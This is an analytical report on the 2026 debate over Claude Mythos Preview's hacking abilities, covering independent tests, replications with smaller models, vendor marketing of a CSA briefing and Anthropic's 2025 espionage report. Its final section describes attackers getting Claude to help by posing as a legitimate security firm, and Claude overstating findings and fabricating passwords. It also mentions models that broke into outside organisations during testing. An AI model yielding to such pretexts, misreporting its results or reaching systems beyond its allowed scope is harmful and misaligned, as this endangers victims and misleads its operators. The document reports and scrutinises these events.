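AISI concluded that the model could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable" company systems on its own once someone had given it network access. AISI could not say whether the model could attack well-defended systems, because the test had no active defenders. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* nevertheless reported that the model "can't reliably execute autonomous attacks on hardened networks", presenting an untested question as a reassuring result.

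The model also failed to complete a second range, which simulated an industrial control system. AISI noted that it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the failure revealed little about its ability to attack industrial equipment. By June, the version released to Glasswing partners had completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). In December, newer OpenAI models beat a much harder network that still had no active defenders.

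These tests supported Anthropic's claim that the model was unusually good at attacking computers. They did not cover the claim about thousands of zero-days in widely used software, because AISI had built the networks itself.

### The complaint about missing evidence

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, objected that Anthropic had not published the evidence people needed to judge its claims. The security writer Davi Ottenheimer made a similar complaint in flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos* after searching the 244-page system card. The card's seven-page cybersecurity section contained no count of zero-days and no false-positive rate (the share of reported flaws that turn out not to be real). The word "thousands" appeared once in the card, describing transcripts that Anthropic had reviewed for a different purpose.

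Ottenheimer acknowledged that the headline number appeared in the technical post and the Glasswing announcement, so reporters had not invented it. But the long, formal document did not support the number.

Anthropic had a good reason to withhold details of unpatched flaws, but disclosing a false-positive rate would not have helped attackers. Anthropic had already paid experts to review 198 reports and could have stated how many they rejected. It also compared Mythos Preview mainly with its own older models, and outsiders without access could not run the comparison.

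Khlaaf and Ottenheimer were therefore right about the public evidence in April. It supported the claim that the model could build difficult exploits for particular targets, but did not establish how many serious flaws the model had found or that other models could not have found them. *Against credulous AI hype*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people should read all documents published with a new model as advertising, though it accepts that this does not make everything in them false.

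### Fort's test of smaller models

The most widely cited technical objection came from Stanislav Fort, founder of AISLE, which sells an AI system for finding software flaws. For *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort took flaws that Anthropic had highlighted and gave the relevant code to small, cheap models. All eight models he tested recognised the FreeBSD flaw, including one that cost $0.11 per million tokens (the units of text that AI companies charge for).

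Fort showed the models only the function, a short block of code, that contained the flaw and explained the function's purpose. Mythos Preview had received a whole program and had to choose which parts to examine. For the OpenBSD flaw, Fort's prompt also told the models to consider what happened when certain numbers became so large that they wrapped around. That was a strong hint, since the wraparound was the hardest part of the flaw to notice. Even so, only one of the eight models explained the whole flaw, another explained part of it, and one called the code "robust".

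A critic on X then gave one of the small models the repaired FreeBSD function, and it still reported a flaw. To Fort's credit, he repeated this check with more models and published the results. The models wrongly called the repaired code vulnerable in 13 of 19 runs. At that rate, a model checking a program with 1,000 sound functions would raise almost 700 false alarms, which someone would have to dismiss to find one real flaw. The rate in an ordinary program would probably be lower, because a repaired function still looks much like a flawed one. But a model that reports flaws almost everywhere will also report a real one when someone shows it the right code.

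Fort stated most of these limits himself. He wrote that the tests did not show small models finding and exploiting flaws unaided, and that his results were an upper bound on what they would do in a fully autonomous search. He argued that a well-designed system can narrow the search first, so that cheap models can do much of the remaining work. AISLE had been using such a system to find flaws in heavily tested software since 2025.

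Others repeated the result with fewer caveats. The investor Tom Tunguz wrote in *The jagged frontier of AI security* that "every single model found the overflow", without mentioning in that passage that Fort had pointed the models to it. Tunguz also wrote that cheaper models produced fewer false positives than several expensive ones. That comparison covered more than 25 models but only one short piece of code.

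Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools, used a method closer to Anthropic's in *Needles and haystacks* (2026). It gave five publicly available models, including Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the whole file containing each flaw. Each model had eight attempts per flaw, and none explained either flaw completely. The models did better when Semgrep showed them only the relevant function. Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini then identified the nature of the FreeBSD flaw every time.

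The penetration tester's essay reports that the models "still mostly failed" at this easier task, which is too harsh a description of the FreeBSD results. Semgrep's test was also small, and eight failures don't show that a model would fail in a longer search. Semgrep's conclusion that AI works best after another tool has narrowed the search also suits its business.

Vidoc Security's *We reproduced Anthropic's Mythos findings with public models* reported a different result with some of the same models. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 both reproduced the FreeBSD flaw but only partly reproduced the FFmpeg one. Opus 4.6 also reproduced the OpenBSD flaw. According to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, AISLE later used its own system to rediscover the FreeBSD flaw with cheap models but did not claim to have rediscovered the OpenBSD one.

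These experiments support a modest version of Fort's objection. Publicly available models could find some of the showcase flaws, given a good system and enough attempts. In April, Carlini and colleagues had already advised defenders without access to Mythos to start looking for bugs with Opus 4.6 or its competitors. In Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026), the security executive Phil Venables gave the same advice to companies that had "panicked" about not getting Mythos.

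The stronger claim, that Mythos Preview could do nothing special, does not follow, because Fort never asked the small models to build and run an exploit. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) made clear in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that Anthropic considered exploits more worrying than discovery, naming exploit-building as one of the main reasons for the restricted release.

### The FFmpeg flaw

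Some critics quoted Anthropic's admission that the flaw it had highlighted in FFmpeg, a video-processing program that many online services use, was "not a critical severity vulnerability". The quotation is accurate, but on its own it gives only a limitation of the finding and omits the rest of what Anthropic reported.

Carlini and colleagues had included the flaw because it was hard to find. Every human reviewer and automated testing tool had missed it since it became exploitable in 2010. They said that an attacker could use it to write a few bytes of data in the wrong place, but that turning this into a working attack would be difficult. They also reported finding other important flaws in FFmpeg, three of which its developers had already fixed. Finding a subtle flaw can show that a model searches well, even if the flaw does little damage.

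The critics could have made a better point using details further into the post. Carlini and colleagues described three discoveries in detail, and none of them let an attacker take over a machine. The OpenBSD flaw caused a crash, the FFmpeg flaw was hard to exploit, and the model failed to build a working exploit for the third flaw, which was in software that runs virtual machines. The evidence for serious attacks came from the FreeBSD and Linux exploits elsewhere in the post.

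### "Fear-based marketing" and GPT-2

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, called Anthropic's approach "fear-based marketing". He was not a neutral critic, since OpenAI competes with Anthropic. *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (Simon Willison's Weblog, 2026) reports that on April 14, a week after the Mythos announcement, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model with looser restrictions on security work. OpenAI also expanded a programme that gave easier access to customers who proved their identity. That programme had started in February, so it was not simply a copy of Glasswing, but both companies were now offering defenders special access to cyber models.

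Altman may have been right about the effect, and the security expert Bruce Schneier also called Glasswing a "fantastic PR move". But a warning can be good marketing and still be true, and AISI's tests later supported OpenAI's own warning about GPT-6 Astra.

OpenAI had faced the same accusation in 2019, and critics of Mythos often brought it up. *Anthropic Wrote 244 Pages About Their AI Model* (kuber.studio, 2026), for example, opens with OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2, a model that wrote fairly convincing text. OpenAI published only a small version in February 2019 because it feared people would use the full model for fake news, spam and impersonation. It released larger versions in stages and the full model in November, by which time it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, co-wrote the GPT-2 paper.

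The precedent fits in some ways. Both companies announced an impressive model, kept it from most of the people who could have tested the claims, and got a lot of publicity. The precedent also shows that a developer can sincerely overestimate a danger.

GPT-2 and Mythos Preview posed different kinds of danger. Nobody could define how much convincing fake text would count as a disaster, and GPT-2's nine-month delay gave the public few practical ways to prepare. A software flaw is a definite fault that its maker can fix during a delay. GPT-2's harmless release is therefore weak evidence about whether Mythos Preview could build exploits. Anthropic also had a more direct commercial motive, because it planned to charge Glasswing participants once their credits ran out, whereas OpenAI eventually gave GPT-2 away.

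### Later evidence about building exploits

A company can publish too little evidence for a claim that turns out to be true. By June there was much better evidence that Mythos Preview could build exploits.

Epoch AI, a research group, combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which measure exploit-building. It estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend (plausible range 3 to 13) and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5). On one of the harder tests, ExploitBench, Mythos Preview fully exploited 16 to 18 of 41 known browser flaws, compared with one or two for GPT-5.5.

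Anthropic's May report cited ExploitBench as an academic benchmark and mentioned only later that the company had supported its development. The test's full public records left out the runs by the released version of Mythos Preview, so outsiders had to rely on the published scores for that version. Neither fact suggests that the result is wrong, and other tests support the same conclusion, but readers should be told about Anthropic's support alongside the score.

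Epoch AI also explained why many people had concluded that GPT-5.5 was as good as Mythos Preview. Some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, rather than the stronger one Anthropic gave its partners. Other tests were too easy to distinguish the two models. Anyone who repeated the claim that the models were equal without giving the version number left out an important condition, probably without knowing it.

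These results also superseded the suggestion in Cal Newport's *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?* that early independent tests made Mythos look more like Opus 4.6 tuned for a handful of benchmarks. Newport's advice to discount companies' claims almost entirely until others have checked them was reasonable in April. It would have misled only readers who treated unchecked claims as false.

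### Later evidence about finding flaws

The improvement in finding flaws is harder to measure. Epoch AI found that the number of serious vulnerabilities reported by 21 large organisations rose after the launch, to 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws that it found in Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 in an earlier version of the browser.

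However, organisations were also searching much harder for flaws, helped by Anthropic's $100 million in credits, so an increase in the number found doesn't measure how good the model is. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was very capable at finding flaws but that older models had already been good at it. Its clearer advantages were fewer false alarms and better judgement about which flaws mattered.

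Sceptics point to curl, a widely used data-transfer program whose code people and AI tools had already examined intensively. Mythos Preview reported five flaws in it. Epoch AI counts one real, low-severity vulnerability and four false positives, though others describe one of the four as an ordinary bug that doesn't affect security. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, saw no evidence that Mythos was better than earlier tools and called the launch "an amazingly successful marketing stunt".

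Defenders of the model replied that there may have been little left to find. That explanation looked weaker in September, when AISLE's *Control Is the New Frontier in Security AI* advertised six further curl vulnerabilities that its maintainers had fixed. AISLE said it found them after systems from OpenAI and Anthropic had found none. AISLE has an obvious interest in that comparison, but the fixes suggest that curl had more vulnerabilities left than the Mythos scan indicated.

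In August, Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here's how they compare to Mythos* also reflected poorly on Mythos, ranking it 15th out of 17 setups at finding one type of flaw, in which a user can reach someone else's data by changing an identification number. A freely downloadable model did better. This partly fits Stamos's forecast that such models would soon catch up at finding bugs, but the test covered only one type of flaw. Semgrep also scored Mythos by a different method from the others and ran it inside a product set up to look for many kinds of problem.

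Fort's narrower objection still stands. Nobody has shown that finding flaws required Mythos Preview, or measured how much better it was than other models given the same time and money. Schneier went further in June. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026), published on Schneier on Security, he wrote that it was "just not true" that Mythos was better at finding vulnerabilities than other models. The evidence doesn't support that much certainty either way. According to the penetration tester's essay, Schneier appears to be an adviser to AISLE.

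### How many of the findings were real

Anthropic's May report finally included the figures that critics had asked for. They cover its own search of more than 1,000 open-source projects.

| Open-source findings by May 22, 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 |
| Rated high or critical by the model | 6,202 |
| Of those, checked by people | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
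| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |

About 91% of the checked reports were real. This is strong evidence against the suspicion that most of the findings were imaginary, and it makes the April claim of "thousands" look sound. Anthropic's partners reported more than ten thousand serious flaws in their own software, but there is no comparable public record of how many of those flaws had been checked by people.

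TensorFeed used the new numbers to calculate a "7.5% true-positive rate", dividing the 1,726 validated findings by all 23,019 findings. Nobody had yet examined most of them, so this calculation counts every unchecked finding as a false alarm.

Only 69% of the real flaws in the table stayed in the top two severity levels after people checked them, although all had started there. In April, reviewers had changed the model's rating in just 11% of cases. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found a bigger gap about five months after the launch, using Anthropic's public list of findings. Where both ratings were available, the model had rated 91.5% of flaws as high or critical, while the software's maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Maintainers may have reason to be lenient about their own code, but April's estimate of the flaws' severity now looks too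 high.

Schneier complained in June that almost none of the flaws had been patched. Anthropic said that 75 of the 530 serious flaws it had reported had been patched, and explained that many maintainers were overwhelmed and some had asked it to slow down. By Garrity's count, the total number of possible flaws had since grown to 26,153, and the public list marked 202 of them as fixed. Garrity's figure of 0.8% is correct but hard to interpret, because Anthropic had told maintainers about fewer than a tenth of the findings. About 8% of the findings it had reported were marked as fixed.

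Garrity, who works for a company that sells vulnerability data, also questioned Anthropic's 91% figure because the list contained more withdrawn findings than fixed ones. The 245 withdrawals made up 9% of the 2,736 entries, which is roughly consistent with Anthropic's figure, though more could follow as maintainers work through the rest. Garrity's other complaint is harder to answer, because Anthropic claimed 421 fixes on its dashboard, more than twice as many as on its own list.

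## How security vendors used Mythos in their marketing

Security companies used Anthropic's findings in their advertising well before anyone knew how many of the reported flaws were real. Many also quoted a free briefing published on April 12, 2026, five days after the Mythos announcement. The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit industry association, released it with the SANS Institute, which sells cybersecurity training, and two other groups. It was a guide for chief information security officers, the executives responsible for a company's security, on building a "Mythos-ready" security programme.

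### Who wrote the briefing

The three lead authors are Rich Mogull of the CSA, Rob T. Lee of SANS, and Gadi Evron. Evron holds a post at the CSA and is also chief executive of Knostic, which sells protection for AI agents. In a press release, the SANS Institute (2026) names other contributors with commercial ties, including Knostic's chief technology officer, the head of Luta Security, and Phil Venables of Ballistic Ventures, which invests in security start-ups. Several former American officials also contributed, including Jen Easterly, who used to run CISA. The contributors represented only themselves. SANS published their job titles, so nobody hid these interests.

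Joyce, a former cybersecurity director of the National Security Agency, contributed to the briefing and recommended it on a personal website. *Getting "Mythos Ready" with your Defenses* (Joyce, 2026) calls it "one of the most important cybersecurity documents of 2026".

The briefing lists 11 priority actions. The first is to point AI agents at the company's own code that week, and the last is to set up a permanent team for finding and fixing flaws within 12 months. In *The "AI Vulnerability Storm"*, a post on Knostic's website, Evron also stresses basic precautions, such as dividing a network into sections and requiring a second proof of identity at login. Another recommendation is to make it easier to bring in new vendors, so that companies can deploy AI-based defences faster. Slow purchasing does delay defences, but Evron, as a start-up's chief executive, also has a commercial interest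 in this advice. The post ends by inviting readers to see how Knostic protects AI agents.

ai-era.pages.dev's *The “AI Vulnerability Storm”*, an apparently AI-generated summary, reports that the briefing ranks poorly managed AI agents among its five critical risks. It also reports that the suggested tools include OpenAnt, a free program from Knostic.

Most of the evidence came from Anthropic and other companies that sell AI or security products, but some came from a government contest and the maintainers of Linux. The most striking number was the average time between when a flaw is disclosed and the first confirmed attack using it. SANS reports that this fell from 2.3 years in 2019 to less than a day in 2026, though ai-era.pages.dev gives the starting year as 2018. The figures come from the Zero Day Clock, a project by the security chief of Sysdig, another vendor.

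A 2026 average calculated in March of that year may be misleading. If the clock groups flaws by disclosure year, the 2026 figure can include only flaws exploited within about three months, because slower attacks had not happened yet. This matters much less for the earlier decline, from 2.3 years in 2018 to about five months in 2023, so attackers probably did get faster.

The contributors wrote the briefing over a weekend. Evron said in the press release that they had done so "because CISOs needed it now, not when it was perfect".

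### How a recommendation became a "mandate"

The ninth action in *CSA Mythos Briefing* (Moin, 2026) is to build a "deception capability". In security, deception means planting decoys, such as fake servers, files or passwords, that raise an alarm when someone touches them. The briefing recommends that companies start building the capability within 90 days and have it working within six months. It rates the risk as "high", one level below "critical". Zscaler, which sells decoys, quoted the action's text in a blog post.

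Moin's headline calls deception "a 90-Day Priority for Every CISO", but the post keeps the six-month horizon. Zscaler's brochure *The CSA Mythos Response* (2026) omits that horizon and describes the recommendation as a "mandate to implement in the next 90 days", which changes a deadline for starting into one for finishing. The CSA also has no power to mandate anything. Another Zscaler brochure, *Defense in Depth with ZPA and Deception*, adds that the company's customers "need only minutes".

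Acalvio also sells decoys. In *CSA’s Mythos Advisory Asks CISOs to Set a 90-Day Clock*, a post on the company's website, Desai (2026) reports that the briefing calls for deception as a "necessary control". The text Moin quotes is milder. It explains that decoys work whatever tool or flaw an attacker uses, and recommends planting them, monitoring behaviour and preparing automatic responses. Desai doesn't mention that deception was ninth on a list of 11, and ends the post by offering a demonstration of Acalvio's product.

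Desai also writes that Mythos found a way to run an attacker's code on OpenBSD, but the OpenBSD flaw only caused a crash. It was FreeBSD that Mythos found a way to take over.

About two weeks later, the same mistake appeared on the website of AFFiNE, which makes note-taking software and did not sell decoys. Allen (2026), in *A Wake-Up Call for Every CISO Heading Into 2026*, uses much of Desai's wording and attributes Desai's example of an attack to the briefing, though Desai had not. Allen also calls deception the briefing's "one defining call to action", so someone who read only this article would think the CSA had written a document about decoys.

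Descriptions of the reviewers' role also became stronger. SANS wrote that more than 250 CISOs had reviewed the briefing, while Zscaler wrote in its brochure that they had "signed off on" the briefing's 11 actions. Allen called the briefing "one of the most peer-reviewed security documents of recent years", though the editing took only a weekend.

The case for decoys is still sensible. Employees have little reason to touch a fake server, so an alarm from one deserves attention even if the attacker used a previously unknown flaw. But the Mythos results in these advertisements are about finding and exploiting flaws, and don't show how well decoys would stop the model. Moin cites a study by the American military and the NSA in which every attacker hit a decoy before a real target, but doesn't say how many attackers there were or whether any were AI models.

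### Other readings of the same briefing

Other companies found support for different products in the briefing. Automox's *What Mythos Ready Means for Your Patch and Remediation Strategy* uses the briefing to discuss patching, which Automox sells. The article reports that Mythos found thousands of zero-days "with a 72% exploit success rate", which makes it sound as if the model could exploit 72% of them. The SANS press release also gives the 72% figure without saying what it is a percentage of.

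Davi Ottenheimer, who had criticised the Mythos system card, noticed that Lee's own summary of the briefing named actions 1, 6 and 11 but skipped deception. In flyingpenguin's *How SANS Mythos Marketing Disappoints Defenders*, Ottenheimer argues that the briefing gave decoys too little attention, because AI could generate thousands of convincing fake systems on which attackers would waste expensive zero-days. Deception therefore has support beyond the companies that sell it, since Ottenheimer was attacking the industry's marketing.

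Ottenheimer's larger complaint was that the briefing never mentions memory-safe programming languages, which prevent a common type of error in how programs use memory. Microsoft has reported that about 70% of its vulnerabilities come from such errors. Rewriting old software in a memory-safe language would remove many flaws permanently, and AI could make the rewriting cheaper. Ottenheimer thinks the industry ignores this solution because training, bug-finding services and monitoring all depend on flaws continuing to exist. That is a plausible motive, but the contributors may also have left out memory-safe languages because rewriting software takes years and they were giving advice for the next 12 months.

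### Vendors who played down the alarm

Some vendors took a calm tone in their marketing. Vectra AI, which monitors networks for intruders, published *Help Over Hype* (Wojtasiak, 2026), an interview with three of its leaders. They said that Mythos would make existing problems worse but not create new kinds. One of them discussed what would follow if Anthropic's account was "even directionally accurate". The article then argues that companies can see attacks most reliably by watching the network.

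*Mythos - what's the real story?* (NCC Group, 2026) took a similar position. The company's consultants called Mythos "an evolution, not a revolution" and less apocalyptic than some headlines suggested, though one also called it "a genuine step change". They warned that a model's findings are only useful if people can check them and fix the real ones. The page gives a lot of practical advice and invites readers to contact the company for more.

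Ontinue, which monitors and responds to attacks for its customers, was much harsher. Jones's *The Scariest Thing About Anthropic Is How Well they make Fear Resonate* accuses Anthropic of "heart-attack marketing", comparing it to a sales presentation that gets darker until the product appears. The post handles some numbers better than the alarmed vendors did. It includes the number of runs that the $20,000 cost covered, and points out that Mozilla's count of 271 Firefox flaws doesn't distinguish harmless bugs from dangerous ones.

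Jones makes the findings look weaker than they were. Jones writes that most of Anthropic's evaluations show roughly that Claude helps people with relevant knowledge "work a bit faster", but leaves out the Anthropic engineers with no security training who used Mythos Preview to get working exploits overnight. Jones also complains that Anthropic warns about a model and "then the model ships anyway", without mentioning that Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview from the public. Jones does accept that the underlying danger is real. Beside the post, Ontinue advertises its threat report, which describes growing abuse of "AI-assisted tooling".

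Gostev, Kaspersky's chief technology expert, was more concerned with whether AI would replace security companies. *What Mythos Really Changes for Cybersecurity Vendors* argues that cheap flaw-finding makes vendors' private data and experienced staff more valuable. Gostev adds that a vendor with 100,000 installations can build better detection than one with 50 clients, an argument that suits a large company like Kaspersky.

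The table also includes two companies whose leaders discussed Mythos with investors, as quoted in Constellation Research's *Cybersecurity vendors ride Mythos-inspired spending wave*.

| Company | Finding it cited | What it kept or left out | What it sells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acalvio | Thousands of flaws, takeover of OpenBSD | Described a crash as a takeover | Decoys |
| Zscaler | 181 Firefox exploits, against two by an older model | Left out that the test had no browser sandbox | Decoys |
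| Automox | Thousands of zero-days, 72% success | Did not explain the 72% alongside it | Patching software |
| Palo Alto Networks | No particular result | Added that freely available models could now compete | A combined security platform |
| Cisco | No particular result | Gave no test conditions | Network equipment |
| Vectra | No particular result | Kept some doubt about Anthropic's account | Network monitoring |
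| NCC Group | No particular result | Kept the need for human checking | Consulting |
| Ontinue | Cost of the search, 271 Firefox flaws | Kept the conditions, left out the novices' exploits | Monitoring and response |
| Kaspersky | No particular result | Gave no test conditions | Security software and threat data |

Five of the nine companies didn't rely on any particular test result. They used the name Mythos as shorthand for faster attacks, so a correction to Anthropic's figures would hardly have affected their advertising. The companies' recommendations are also very weak evidence of the size of the threat, because they depended little on how dangerous each company thought the model was. Acalvio was alarmed and Vectra was calm, but both recommended what they already sold.

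### Share prices

Investors first heard about Mythos through a leak in late March and initially treated it as bad news for security companies. Webull's *Anthropic Locks Down Claude Mythos Over Hack Risk* reports that CrowdStrike fell 7% and Palo Alto Networks 6% in one session. Tenable, which helps companies find vulnerabilities, fell 8.3% that day (ShareCompare, 2026). One fear was that AI would replace some of these products, but analysts at the investment bank Stephens suggested that AI like Mythos might increase threats rather than reduce the need for security (Kumaresan, 2026, *CRWD, PANW, OKTA, ZS Stocks Tumble*).

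Eleven days after the fall in share prices, Anthropic named CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks as partners in Project Glasswing. CrowdStrike's shares rose 6.2% and Palo Alto's nearly 5%. Investors had learned that the two companies would get to use the model and that Anthropic was presenting them as part of the defence, though not that the model was harmless.

CrowdStrike's stock rise had another possible cause. SentiSense's *CrowdStrike Holdings Stock Surges 5.88% Amid Strategic Partnerships* notes that the company announced an extra $500 million for share buybacks at the same time.

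Between April and the end of May, both companies' shares rose more than 70%, according to *Mythos rejuvenated the cybersecurity sector*. Part of the rise was probably a recovery, because investors had sold security shares earlier in the year. An analyst at the investment bank Jefferies said people "probably got a little over their skis". By November, Palo Alto's shares had nearly doubled over the year, according to MarketWatch's *Palo Alto Networks' stock gets a fresh AI-fueled boost from earnings* (2026).

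Share prices are a poor measure of danger. Investors were estimating the companies' future profits, which could rise because of a real threat, an exaggerated one or a good partnership.

### Did customers spend more?

Most of the evidence about spending comes from the vendors. Palo Alto Networks' chief executive, Nikesh Arora, said that after eight years of trying to interest other chief executives in cybersecurity, "I couldn't, but Dario did a phenomenal job by having Mythos." ThreatCluster's *Cybersecurity Stocks Surge Amid AI Hacking Threats* (2026) reports that more than 1,200 customers contacted the company for help, though these enquiries may not have led to purchases. CrowdStrike's chief executive, George Kurtz, mentioned Mythos 11 times on one earnings call and said that it had increased the company's recurring revenue. SentinelOne's finance chief was more cautious and told investors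 that such changes in spending take several quarters or years.

Kurtz later offered a broader statistic, which Thoelcke (2026) reports in *Almost Half of the Cyberattacks CrowdStrike Tracks Are Now AI-Assisted*. The figure covers only the attacks CrowdStrike tracks and, like the MIT ransomware figure, depends on what counts as using AI.

The companies' accounts show strong growth but don't show that Mythos caused it. secwatch.observer's *Palo Alto Networks Q1 FY27 revenue $3.44B (+39%), raises FY27 guide* (2026) summarises Palo Alto's November results, in which quarterly revenue rose 39% from a year earlier. In its previous results, the company reported a 63% rise in recurring revenue from its newer products, but 金融界's *Palo Alto(PANW.US)Q4电话会* (2026), a Chinese account of that earnings call, gives full-year growth of only 17%, 25% and 21% for its three main platforms. These figures measure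 different things, but the 21% was calculated as if the company's structure had not changed, which suggests that acquisitions explain part of the 63%.

CrowdStrike added 58% more recurring revenue in its third quarter than it had a year earlier. 24/7 Wall St.'s *CrowdStrike's Record Q3 Overshadowed by $43.9B Zscaler Deal* (2026) attributes the increase to customers moving more of their security to CrowdStrike under a flexible licence. Growth had also sped up for five quarters in a row, so the acceleration began in 2025, before Mythos was publicly known.

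Some of the extra demand was probably a response to real danger rather than to advertising. By June there was good independent evidence that Mythos Preview could build exploits, and Constellation Research also mentions a later attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face.

Some of the demand was probably a response to the publicity. Cisco's chief executive, Chuck Robbins, said that Mythos had led customers to review equipment too old to receive patches, and predicted a long "super cycle" of sales. That equipment was already unsafe before April. Mythos may have made it riskier to keep, but also prompted executives to consider a risk they had ignored. Replacing the equipment could be a good decision even if the publicity exaggerated what the model could do.

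Sales totals can't separate these causes, because either would increase sales. Researchers could compare orders before and after the independent tests, or check whether customers bought protection against the kinds of attack those tests had demonstrated. No public study appears to have done either.

### Advice that holds for a small threat or a large one

The best defence of this marketing is that it spread useful advice quickly. NCC Group recommends fixing internet-facing systems first, handling simple, reversible fixes separately so that complicated ones don't delay them, and giving AI agents access only to what they need. These steps would help a company even if Mythos had never existed. Many executives had presumably heard similar advice before and not acted on it, so an alarming announcement may have finally prompted them to act.

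A non-profit's response suggests that vendors could have given much of this advice with less alarm. In the Center for Internet Security's *Mythos AI*, Tony Sager accepts that AI will find more flaws, and find them faster, but warns readers not "to confuse acceleration with transformation". Sager expects most of the flaws to be familiar types, and attackers still have to find a way to use a flaw to achieve their goal. A company with secure settings, a divided network and several layers of defence could block most realistic attacks even before a patch exists.

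Sager describes the CSA's core recommendations as keeping accurate lists of equipment, using secure settings, dividing networks and patching continuously. He does not mention decoys here. This reading of the briefing also suits his center, which publishes security guidelines covering these basics and promotes an information-sharing group that now charges for membership. But following these recommendations would not require a company to buy a new product.

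The size of the threat matters more when a company has to decide how quickly to act and how much to spend. Even patching faster is risky, because an update can break a working system or contain malicious code. According to ai-era.pages.dev, the briefing accounts for this by also recommending a delay before installing some updates. A hospital that can afford either decoys or replacements for its unpatchable machines needs to know which attacks are likely, and a brochure with a 90-day deadline doesn't include that information.

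## Company reports of real attacks involving AI

Most of the findings that vendors quoted about Mythos came from tests. AI companies also publish accounts of real attacks, in which a model reached systems belonging to people or organizations outside the company. Other researchers can sometimes repeat a test but not an attack, and the AI company often holds most of the records of the attack. If the victim is publicly identified, they may be able to confirm or contradict the company's account.

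In November 2025 Anthropic reported that spies had misused its model, and could present itself as the company that caught them. In 2026 four developers acknowledged that their own models had broken into other organisations during testing. Those admissions are much harder to use as advertising, so comparing them with the 2025 report helps test the suspicion that companies publicise danger to sell their products.

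### Anthropic's espionage report

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) is a 13-page report on a group that used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to attack companies and government agencies. Anthropic believed the group was working for the Chinese state. The company noticed the activity in mid-September 2025 and disclosed it on November 13, when it also published a shorter summary under the same title.

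The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, and Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of break-ins. It gave no exact number, so readers can't work out how often the attacks succeeded.

The most striking figure was Claude's share of the work, 80 to 90%. In the full report, this is a share of the "tactical" work, meaning the individual steps of an attack. In the summary, it became a share of "the campaign", which would also include choosing the targets and building the software that directed Claude. Humans did both, and they also made perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign, such as whether to start attacking a network and which data to take.

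Anthropic did not explain exactly how it calculated Claude's share of the work. In one of its examples, Claude worked for one to four hours and a human for two to ten minutes, so Claude's share of the time would be between 86% and 99%. Counting important decisions instead of time would make the human share much larger.

According to the report, Claude "frequently overstated findings and occasionally fabricated data", for example by claiming to have passwords that didn't work, so the attackers had to check its results. Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The milder summary omits the word "frequently" and states that Claude "didn't always work perfectly" and "occasionally" invented passwords or presented public information as secret.

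The summary also exaggerated Claude's speed at first, stating that it had made thousands of requests per second. Anthropic corrected this the next day to thousands of requests, "often multiple per second". The original figure could easily have been several hundred times too high. Unlike MIT with its ransomware figure, Anthropic added a note giving both versions, so anyone who had repeated the mistake could discover it.

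### What outsiders could check

Security researchers complained that Anthropic had published no technical indicators. These are traces of an attack, such as internet addresses or the fingerprints of malicious files, that other companies can search for in their own records. Outsiders can also use them to test a report, as Maschmeyer and colleagues did with Trend Micro's. Anthropic's report doesn't name the victims either.

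The lack of public evidence is partly excusable. The attackers relied mostly on freely available tools, which probably leave fewer distinctive traces than custom malware, and Anthropic wrote that it had shared information with the authorities, industry partners and some of the affected organisations. But the public had only Anthropic's word for the number of break-ins, how much of the work Claude did and the link to China.

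TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* reports that experts thought Anthropic had played down the human role, and that some suspected the claims were a marketing tactic. The article exaggerates the claim it criticises by describing the attacks as "fully AI-orchestrated", although Anthropic had described the decisions humans made and written that an obstacle to full autonomy remained.

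The end of Anthropic's report gives the critics some support. Anthropic asks why anyone should keep releasing models that can do this, and answers that the same abilities make Claude "crucial for cyber defense". It advises security teams to experiment with AI. The attack was good evidence that Claude could help attackers, but the only evidence that it could help defenders was that Anthropic's own investigators had used it to analyse their data. The original report therefore attached a product to a finding before any vendor had quoted it. Anthropic also suggests that less experienced groups might now be able to carry out such attacks, though the group it caught was well funded and professional.

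Other parts of the report were awkward for the company. The attackers used a commercial product with its normal safety training, and got Claude to help by pretending to work for a legitimate security firm. Tests run without safeguards could not have revealed that weakness.

Semafor argued the day after publication that disclosures like this one had improved Anthropic's reputation, making it look like one of the most transparent AI companies. The article also gave an opposing view, based on research suggesting that scandals damage a company's image.

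### Forrester's defence of these reports

*AI Vendor Threat Research And Cybersecurity's Cynicism Problem*, from the research and advisory firm Forrester, argues that security teams who dismiss AI companies' reports of attacks as hype will miss useful information and be less prepared. Only AI companies can see how attackers use their models, so there would be much less evidence without these reports. Companies that expect ridicule may well disclose less. Forrester also found it inconsistent that security professionals, after complaining for years about companies hiding attacks, were now complaining about companies that described them.

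Forrester acknowledged the commercial motive, writing "It is marketing", and explained that distrust discourages businesses from buying AI. A report that a developer detected an attack, stopped it and improved its safeguards can therefore reassure customers, even if the attack is frightening.

This defence also has a commercial side. Forrester suggests that security managers use the reports as "ammo" when asking for bigger budgets, recommends its own framework for securing AI, and invites clients to book a session.

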